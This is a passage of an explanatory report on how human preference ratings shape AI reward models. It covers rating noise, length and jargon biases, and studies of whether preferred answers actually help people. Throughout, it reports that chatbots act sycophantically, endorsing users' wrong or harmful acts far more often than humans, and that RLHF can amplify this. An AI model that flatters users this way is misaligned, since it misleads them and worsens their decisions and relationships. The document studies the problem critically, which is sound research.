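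The measure is also questionable because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts. A careful annotator's ratings should vary within a theme, while someone who gives every prompt 100 looks perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read that difference as evidence that inconsistency makes labels too lenient. They leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

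### Preferences made on the spot

People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave answers that were close to random. In other cases people have relevant views but form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this "the construction of preference". It helps explain why a treatment appeals to people more when it is described as having a 90 percent survival rate than when it is described as having a 10 percent mortality rate.

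Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that in 25 of them, including the "Hello" ratings, the person had no real preference to report. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences. In one of these, a participant gave 87 and then 54 to a model that declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, a reply that could reasonably seem balanced or evasive. The researchers attributed four cases to carelessness or confusion and one to a real but unsettled view. These are their interpretations, and because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, the counts don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general.

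Purely random ratings do less damage than ratings that follow wording or layout. If raters with a real preference choose answer A over answer B 88 percent of the time, the answers' scores differ by 2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If a fifth of raters choose at random instead, A still wins 80 percent of the time and the difference shrinks to about 1.4, so the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly. When ratings follow wording or layout, collecting more of them reinforces the reward model's error.

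Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain these inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks. They also point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeated ratings cannot reveal this problem, because each annotator could be perfectly consistent.

### Stated priorities and rewarded features

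Some influences on ratings are consistent across thousands of conversations. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed PRISM participants' ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 models. Before chatting, the 1,396 participants had rated how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them. On average, they gave helpfulness 90 out of 100 and being factual and informative 89. Several models answered each participant's opening prompt, so Chen and colleagues could compare how the same person rated different answers to the same request.

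Of the features measured, length had the strongest influence on ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. The table shows how many points a rating changed when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answers, after controlling for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | Change in rating (points) |
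|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Phrases expressing caution | about 0 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 |

Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. They may often have been right, since the median answer had only 57 words and an extra sentence could add something useful.

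Whether people reward the qualities they say matter to them depends on how those qualities are measured. Chen and colleagues first measured them with simple properties of the text, such as the density of numbers and capitalized words for factual content. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reward these properties more. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. So developers can learn something about people's ratings from their stated priorities, but not much about how long an answer should be or whether it should use a list.

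Chen and colleagues learned more about length from participants' direct requests. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, and those who had asked for more detail rewarded it more. The researchers detected at least one request for a longer answer from 24 percent of participants and at least one for a shorter answer from 7 percent, although their method missed many indirect requests.

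People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to choose which of two emails they would rather have AI help draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important consideration, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency did not.

### Confidence, jargon and vagueness

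Raters who don't check the facts have to judge accuracy by other cues, and a confident tone seems to be one of them. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid the instructions from the crowdworkers. They then checked a sample of answers themselves and compared the errors they found with those the crowdworkers reported. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in the models' ordinary answers, although Hosking and colleagues found fewer. This suggests that raters may underrate the accuracy of an honest chatbot, particularly if it hedges, though the models date from 2023 and the researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

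Training can lead a reward model to favor such cues more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model add one of these features to an answer, then remove it in a second rewrite, so that both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Across these pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of a strong reward model and −0.12 with people's. For jargon and vagueness, the four reward models they tested disagreed with the majority of human raters more than half the time.

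The training data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of the comparisons used to train these reward models, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54 percent of the time when only one of the two contained it. Many of those answers probably also showed expertise, and when Bharadwaj and colleagues added only jargon to an answer, people liked it less. The reward models had apparently learned to reward the jargon itself, which the raters did not favor. In the terms used earlier, this is a prediction gap (*R* − *P*).

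### Agreement with the user

By contrast, the reward models preferred the flattering version of an answer about as often as people did, so any problem with flattery starts with the ratings. Flattery is part of a wider failing called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of annotators' choices between answers. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected which answer annotators preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, and annotators also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage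 points.

Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers without internet access a user's misconception and two replies, one that endorsed it persuasively and one that explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. Since the misconception was someone else's, the persuasive reply probably misled those who chose it rather than flattering them.

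*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and also whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a valid claim is not a fault. In the HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own prompts, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to study differences in values.

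Much of this preference was for agreement with true claims. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The worrying exception was Chatbot Arena's 23.4-point gap for invalid claims about morality or relationships, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Human annotators in general don't seem to strongly prefer flattery, but some groups of raters reward agreement when they shouldn't.

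*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, suggests that such differences may arise partly because raters reward answers that agree with their own views. If so, the bias should be strongest when raters wrote the prompts themselves. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, though the three datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, it matters for user feedback, where the person rating an answer nearly always wrote the prompt.

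### How a small bias grows

Shapira and colleagues also show mathematically how training can increase a bias towards agreement. Suppose the shopper tells the chatbot, wrongly, that the second television is 8K. Every possible answer either agrees with this or corrects it, and the reward model can learn which kind to favor only from comparisons between the two.

If raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user 55 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, between the two answers. Let *B* be the average of this difference over all such pairs. If the formula fits the raters' choices, the reward model's average score will be exactly *B* higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, so a positive *B* means the reward model favors agreement.

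Training then multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales, as described earlier. Let *A* be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The share of agreeing answers changes by

Cov(*A*, exp(*r*/β)) / mean of exp(*r*/β)

where the covariance and the mean are taken over the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(*r*/β), and in that case training makes agreement more common. When optimization is light, the change is approximately

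*p*(1 − *p*)*B*/β

where *p* is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief. If the starting model never agrees, training has nothing to amplify.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the shopper's existing belief 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.20 higher than every correction, a gap that means the raters were nearly indifferent. With β at 1, the best policy agrees 23 percent of the time. With β at 0.1 it agrees 65 percent of the time, and with β at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, more than 99.9 percent. Real training may stop short of these figures, but it moves in the same direction.

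In practice, scores vary among both agreeing answers and corrections. Suppose an agreeing answer has a 60 percent chance of beating each of nine corrections, but only a 1 percent chance of beating a tenth that is unusually clear. It wins 54 percent of its comparisons overall, yet its average score advantage, *B*, is about −0.09, so light training makes agreement less common. Heavy optimization favors the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

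Shapira and colleagues tested the argument on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of *N* answers produced more sycophancy as *N* grew, while on the others it produced less.

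This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects in 2023 when they optimized answers against the reward model for Claude 2. The model repeated users' mistakes less often with best-of-*N* sampling but more often during reinforcement learning. Its feedback on users' work also became more biased towards what they wanted to hear during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so ratings can't be the only cause.

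Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a bias of this kind grew during training, though they used an AI judge instead of human raters. They had a language model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rubrics rewarded agreement outright, including one that favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on each rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value. The models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately more often than their counterparts, by 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and by 3 points after 1,000. Because they had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, the experiment shows that a bias can grow this way but not how much it grows in ordinary training.

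### Useful style or bias

The length, tone and format that raters prefer can be useful to a reader. A longer answer may explain more, a numbered list is easier to follow while cooking, and an encouraging tone may keep a nervous student reading. A developer who treated every such preference as a bias would make answers worse.

When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed only an answer's formatting, people preferred the version with a list about as often as reward models did. The researchers then retrained the reward models on examples in which the answer with an added feature, such as a list, jargon or vagueness, always lost. This brought the models closer to people's judgements on jargon and vagueness, but disagreement on lists rose from 13 to 17 percent.

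Some of the reward for length also seems reasonable. In PRISM, participants rewarded length more when their prompts were longer or the topic was controversial, and less if they had asked for brevity elsewhere. This pattern suggests that they were at least partly judging whether a longer answer was useful, rather than preferring length by reflex.

Another test of a style is whether it makes people miss more errors, and confidence did so in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers with more complex language, so readers who trusted those answers more were using a reasonable clue. That clue might become less reliable if developers trained on it, since a model can learn to write complex sentences without learning more facts. For agreement, the test is whether raters still reward it when the user is wrong.

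All of these tests compare ratings with other ratings or with error counts. To learn whether a style benefits readers, researchers would have to give people the same facts in different styles and measure what they understood or managed to do.

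## Do preferred answers help people complete tasks?

A few studies have measured both what people preferred and what they then managed to do. One of the most direct, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people can tell in advance which of two step-by-step plans from language models will help them more. In the study, 126 people followed such plans to answer maths and trivia questions on Planorama, a website built for the research.

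### Planorama

Balepur and colleagues chose 300 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan. Half were maths word problems and half were trivia questions that required looking up several facts. For each question, a language model wrote two plans that differed in detail, length or strategy and did not give away the answer. Most participants first compared the two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately. The website then showed them one of the two plans, chosen at random, one step at a time. They had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths and a search tool for trivia. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

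Participants were randomly assigned a plan to follow. If they had followed the plans they picked, a plan that appealed to strong solvers would have looked more helpful than it was. But one plan could still have gotten the better solvers by chance, because only about eight people used each plan. Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would know the answer after using the first.

To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the people who answered it. The model assigns each participant a skill θ and each combination of question and plan a difficulty β. The chance of a correct first answer is

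P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

where γ sets how sharply success depends on skill. This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, with a person competing against a task instead of one answer competing against another.

Suppose γ is 1, plan A has a difficulty of 0, and plan B has a difficulty of 1, so A is the better plan. If A happens to go to weak solvers with a skill of −1, 27 percent of them succeed. If B goes to strong solvers with a skill of 1, 50 percent succeed. B has the higher raw success rate, but the model can still identify A as the better plan because it also uses the same people's results on other questions.

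A similar equation models speed, on the assumption that people with more skill should reach a correct answer sooner. It excludes time spent on wrong answers, because a slow failure could mean either confusion or persistence. The plan with the lower difficulty counts as the more helpful of the two for each question.

The table shows how often several possible training signals picked that plan. Guessing would score 50 percent.

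| Signal | Maths (%) | Trivia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan that most users preferred | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Plan that GPT-4o preferred as a judge | 58.7 | 56.3 |
| Plans that six reward models scored higher | 51.3 to 60.0 | 50.7 to 53.3 |
| Plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57.3 | 62.7 |

Even the best signal, the success of an agent that followed the plans with similar tools, was a weak guide to what would work for people, with accuracy below 63 percent. The agent was a version of GPT-4o. The reward models predicted which plan would help it only 35 to 43 percent of the time, worse than the 50 percent expected by chance.

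Participants predicted poorly which plan would make them faster and more accurate. Because the question specified speed and accuracy, their answers can't have reflected a taste for something else, such as an entertaining plan. Paid annotators are usually in a similar position, because they judge an answer without having to use it.

### How much of the gap is noise?

The scores in the table probably understate how well users forecast. Suppose 70 percent of people succeed with one plan and 60 percent with the other. If eight people try each, the better plan will come out ahead only about 66 percent of the time, counting ties as half, so even someone who always knew the better plan would score only about 66 percent. Data on speed should help somewhat, and item response theory corrects for differences in skill, but neither makes up for having so few attempts.

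The sample is also small. Across all 300 questions, users' preferences scored about 54 percent, with a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so they could have modest forecasting ability or none. The differences between most of the signals in the table are too small to rank them confidently.

Another of the study's tests does not require deciding which plan was better. The website ignored people's choices, so some got the plan they had picked and others got the one they had rejected. If people knew what would help them, the first group should have done better. Balepur and colleagues found few differences between the groups in accuracy or speed. This is stronger evidence than the table, and it also counts against the idea that each person picked well for themselves but the majority vote hid it. Personalizing a model to each user's preferences would therefore not have helped much here.

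The plans were generally useful. People who followed either plan tended to do better than people who chose to write their own, although that comparison was not randomized.

### Preferred but unhelpful plans

Most users preferred the less helpful plan on 129 of the 300 questions. Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases and found that some plans had flaws that appeared only in use. For one trivia question, users had to name the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team, originated. Users preferred a plan to look this up in a single search, but when one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the answer.

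Another question asked for the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan was to look for his "major films" and the other was to look for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, perhaps because its wording was more engaging, but it led five of them to the page for *John Carter*. Of the people who used the second plan, 67 percent answered correctly, compared with all of those who used the first.

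People also favored familiar methods. In one maths problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point baskets per game, and the question is how many three-pointers she averages per game. Most users preferred to work with season totals and divide by 15 at the end. The other plan was to divide first, which gives 23 points per game, then subtract 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-point baskets. That leaves 9 points, or three three-pointers. Both methods are correct, but 30 percent of people succeeded with the first and 100 percent with the second, presumably because the second kept the numbers small.

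The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and some of the 129 cases must be due to chance. But an analysis of failed attempts supports the idea that a plan can be correct and still hard to use. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failures by people and by the agent on some of the least helpful plans, and most came from carrying out a valid step incorrectly. For example, one plan told the user to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", and the user counted six letters instead of seven.

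An expert who checked that plan for errors would have approved it. Better-informed raters would not necessarily close the gap, because they still might not know what happens when an ordinary person tries to follow the plan. For the same reason, rewarding a model only for correct steps would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Programmers and their assistants

Planorama's users gave their preferences before they followed a plan, but in an earlier experiment programmers judged an assistant while using it and again afterwards. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve short coding tasks. Each person worked alone or with one of seven language models, which either suggested code as the participant typed or answered questions in a chat window. The participants completed 888 tasks.

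The researchers recorded how often people accepted the suggested code, and asked them at the end to rate the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 10. People without an assistant averaged 400 seconds per task. The time changes below combine the typing and chat versions of each model, but the acceptance rates cover only the typing version.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating |
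|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.2 |

CodeLlama-34b saved people about a minute per task, yet they accepted its suggestions least often and gave it the lowest rating. CodeLlama-7b, a smaller model from the same family, saved no time but got a higher rating. In the chat version, people using the larger model finished tasks 23 percent faster than those using the smaller one (95 percent interval, 3 to 39 percent).

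Participants' comments suggest why. More than half of those who commented on the larger model's autocomplete suggestions complained that the model lacked context, and some suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Its chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Users noticed these annoyances but could not easily notice the minute they saved, because they never did the same task without the model.

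Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences did not track performance, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be chance. No assistant significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. GPT-3.5 had both the highest rating and the largest time saving in the table, while the order of the other two models was reversed. Three models are too few to establish much about ratings in general, and these three are very weak by current standards.

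### Satisfaction, quality and effort

Finishing a task is only part of the benefit, because a good result can take too much work. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, compared people's ratings with both the quality of the result and the effort it took. They analyzed 184 completed sessions in which people worked with AI agents on travel plans, data tables or research summaries, and 42 in which people used a chatbot to help make a chart. A language model graded each result against a rubric, and its grades correlated at about 0.7 with those of two of the researchers.

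The study measured effort by the amount of text in the conversation, with the agent's text given half the weight of the user's because reading is faster than writing. Of the travel plans with the top quality grade, one took 854 weighted tokens (words or parts of words) and another took 60,324, about 70 times as many. A developer who recorded only plan quality would have rated the two sessions equally successful.

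People's ratings were almost unrelated to the graded quality. The correlations for six kinds of rating ranged from −0.09 to +0.14, and users' own rating of the outcome had the highest.

How ratings related to effort depended on what people were asked to rate. When quality was held constant, people who had longer sessions with the agents were less satisfied (a correlation of −0.24). But in the chart task, people who had longer sessions were more confident in their results (+0.41), even though the results were no better. Perhaps they felt that so much work must have paid off. The other four ratings showed no clear relation to effort. Training on satisfaction might therefore produce a more concise agent, while training on confidence might produce one that prolongs the work.

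These are correlations in fairly small samples, and the rubric grade is itself a proxy. The language model that graded travel plans could check whether a plan was complete but not whether the traveler would enjoy the trip, so some of the disagreement may reflect information that users had and the grader lacked. Longer conversations correlated with better research summaries (+0.55) but worse charts (−0.48), so a general penalty for length would be a mistake.

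People may also care about something other than the result. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a computer game, each working with a software agent to catch moving targets for a shared score. The five agents followed fixed rules and were not language models. One, called Ignorant, pursued the most valuable targets regardless of what its partner was doing. Its teams scored highest when targets were scarce and nearly highest when targets were plentiful, but people chose it over another agent only 20 to 23 percent of the time.

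Neither the person's score nor the agent's clearly affected which agent people chose. They preferred agents whose scores were close to their own, and when targets were scarce, they disliked agents that took targets people were already chasing. These choices were mistakes if only the team's score mattered, but people play games partly to take part, and many want the same from their work. The preference for a considerate partner may be better evidence of welfare than the score, though the experiment can't settle this.

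### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

The clearest evidence that people can misjudge the benefit of an AI tool after using it comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which averaged about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one.

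Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. Even at the low end of that interval, their later estimate was off by 22 percentage points. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39 and 38 percent.

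Screen recordings show that when the developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is a benefit in itself and may be why the work felt faster.

The developers estimated how much time they saved but did not rate individual answers, so the trial is only indirect evidence about training data. It suggests, though, that a user who gives a coding assistant a thumbs-up for saving time may be wrong about how much time it saved.

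The slowdown may not apply to other settings. Becker and colleagues warn that their developers knew large, mature projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. An outside reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, put the probability of a slowdown at 66 to 79 percent after allowing for the variation usually seen between trials, and found the result compatible with either a large slowdown or a large speedup. These caveats make AI's average effect on programmers less certain, but they don't explain why the 16 developers misjudged its effect on their own work.

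The tools have also improved greatly since early 2025. METR started a second trial in August 2025, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably led the trial to underestimate the benefit. For the 10 developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

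Later that year, METR tried a design that didn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two AI models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. This small pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model sped people up.

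Self-reports are still much more favorable than most experiments. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that they hardly need and that would once have taken weeks.

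METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

### Students who practised with a chatbot

A tool can improve performance on a task and still leave the user worse off, as when a student gets a finished essay and learns nothing. Imai and colleagues therefore suggest that when the goal is learning, quality should mean what students remember or can later do alone.

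*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 percent. When all the students then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without a chatbot, while the hints largely prevented this loss.

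The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and the loss showed up only on the later exam. A thumbs-up at the end of a practice session would have rewarded the chatbot that harmed their learning. So would the practice score, even though it measures task success objectively. The success of the hint-giving version suggests that the problem was how the chatbot helped, so a developer who measured learning could have fixed it.

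### Where ratings did better

People's judgements were sometimes reasonable guides. In the game that Mayer and colleagues studied, an agent called Omit avoided any target its partner was chasing. People chose it over other agents 62 to 65 percent of the time, and its teams scored about as well as those with another agent, Ignorant. Players could see whether an agent was getting in their way, and avoiding interference also helped the team.

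Planorama reports a similar case, in which users preferred plans with fewer steps. These plans tended to help people more in trivia but made no detectable difference in maths. Users can see how long a trivia plan is before they follow it, and each extra search uses up part of the three-minute limit.

Decisions that people make after trying something may also be more informative than their first reactions. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether code that programmers had accepted was still in their work 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than code from CodeLlama-7b. These survival rates matched the time savings better than the acceptance rates did. People often accept a suggestion just to see it laid out properly, then delete it. Still, programmers accepted so few of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions that the ones they accepted may have been unusually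 good.

The developers in METR's study misjudged how AI affected their speed, but they were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. They had years of practice at this because they could see how long each task took once they finished it. But no one does the same task both with and without AI, so ordinary experience gives developers little chance to learn how much time it saves.

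In the agent sessions, satisfaction fell as effort rose, while most other ratings did not. This may be because people can feel how tiring a conversation was, but to judge how much it helped, they have to imagine how things would have gone without it. If so, developers should trust ratings more for qualities that users experience directly, such as interruptions, delays and wasted effort, than for time saved or skills learned. This explanation fits the results, but none of the studies was designed to test it.

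## Do preferred answers serve people's beliefs, relationships and well-being?

When someone asks a chatbot whether to apologize to a friend, there is no correct answer to check the advice against, and its consequences may take weeks to appear. Such conversations are common. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) cites a South Korean government survey in which 44 percent of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health or counseling. Of those, 18 percent said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner.

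### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers. The main comparison used 3,027 requests for personal advice that already had a human answer, either a popular Reddit reply or a professional columnist's advice. GPT-4o sorted the answers by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, explicitly did not endorse it, or took no clear position. The researchers dropped the last group and calculated the share of the rest that endorsed the user.

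The abstract reports that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The figure is a difference in percentage points, and The Decoder, a technology news site, correctly reported the gaps that way. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead describes a chatbot as 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the reader's view. The counts in a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), show that people endorsed the user in 39 percent of the answers that took a position, while the models did so in 77 to 94 percent, or 87 percent on average. A rate 49 percent higher than 39 percent would be only 58 percent, well below even the lowest model's 77 percent.

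The average gap on these requests is therefore about 48 percentage points, and the models were more than twice as likely as people to endorse the user. The 49 in the abstract seems to be the average of this gap and the results from two other sets of prompts (51 and 47).

Most answers took no clear position, so excluding them changes the percentages a lot. Across all answers, the models differed from people more in how rarely they objected than in how often they endorsed the user. GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19 percent of its answers, compared with 12 percent for people, and two of the 11 models did so about as rarely as people. People explicitly withheld endorsement in 19 percent of their answers, while GPT-4o did so in 2 percent and no model did so in more than about 7 percent.

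The second set of prompts was 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes. The researchers selected only posts whose top-voted comment judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. One poster had hung bags of trash on a tree because a park had no bins. The human reply was that visitors should take their trash home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". The third set was 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47 percent of the answers that took a position, with a range from 22 to 71 percent.

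### Certainty and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

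Participants who received agreement were more certain they had been right, by 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and 1.0 point for their own. They were also less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior, by about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received agreement.

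Participants rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, had more trust in the model's competence and integrity, and said they were more likely to use it again. Many also seem to have believed they were getting an outside opinion. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, 7 percent of participants' written comments about the agreeing model called it objective or unbiased, close to the 8 percent for the critical model. In the second experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

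Some participants in that experiment were also told that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote every reply. People gave the reply lower ratings for trust when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

The preference for agreement was modest. When people discussed their own conflicts, they rated the agreeing model's quality 0.46 points higher on the seven-point scale, and the critical model still averaged about 5. Judging by the reported margin of error, a random rating of the agreeing model would be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59 percent of the time. Even a preference that small matters in training. In the earlier shopper example, heavy optimization turned a 55 percent preference for agreement into a model that almost always agreed.

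The experiments show less clearly who was harmed. The comparison model in the third experiment was told to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's certainty rather than agreement raising it. Cheng and colleagues say they included no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

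The researchers had also asked for conflicts in which a reasonable person could side with either party. Some participants may therefore have been right not to apologize, and the critical model may have talked others into apologizing for something that was not their fault. This is less of a problem for the imagined disputes, because Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In all three experiments, people reported what they intended to do minutes after reading the advice, and nobody checked whether they later made up with the other person.

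The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies between friendly and machine-like. Agreement changed people's judgement of the dispute about equally in both styles. But according to the preprint's estimates, it raised trust in the model's integrity by about 0.6 points when the replies were machine-like and by almost nothing when they were friendly. People may give an honest chatbot better ratings if it is also kind, though the estimated difference between the two styles is imprecise.

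### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

Hall and Hart (2026) included an ordinary chatbot, which those experiments lacked. They ask in the title of their *Computers in Human Behavior* paper whether AI encourages lax thinking or "the human preference for validation" makes it that way. According to Lee, 438 people each chose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the person's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default behavior.

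People who talked to the validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more interested in using it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of greater mental effort. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one on appeal, enjoyment and effort.

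Developers training on these users' ratings would therefore favor the validating chatbot if they asked how much people enjoyed the conversation, but the challenging one if they asked how much people had learned. Neither rating shows which chatbot gave better advice. A feeling of having learned is weak evidence of learning, since the students in Turkey who practised maths with a chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. Longer replies are ambiguous too, because people who meet an objection may write more just to defend themselves. Hall and Hart did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and each person had only one conversation.

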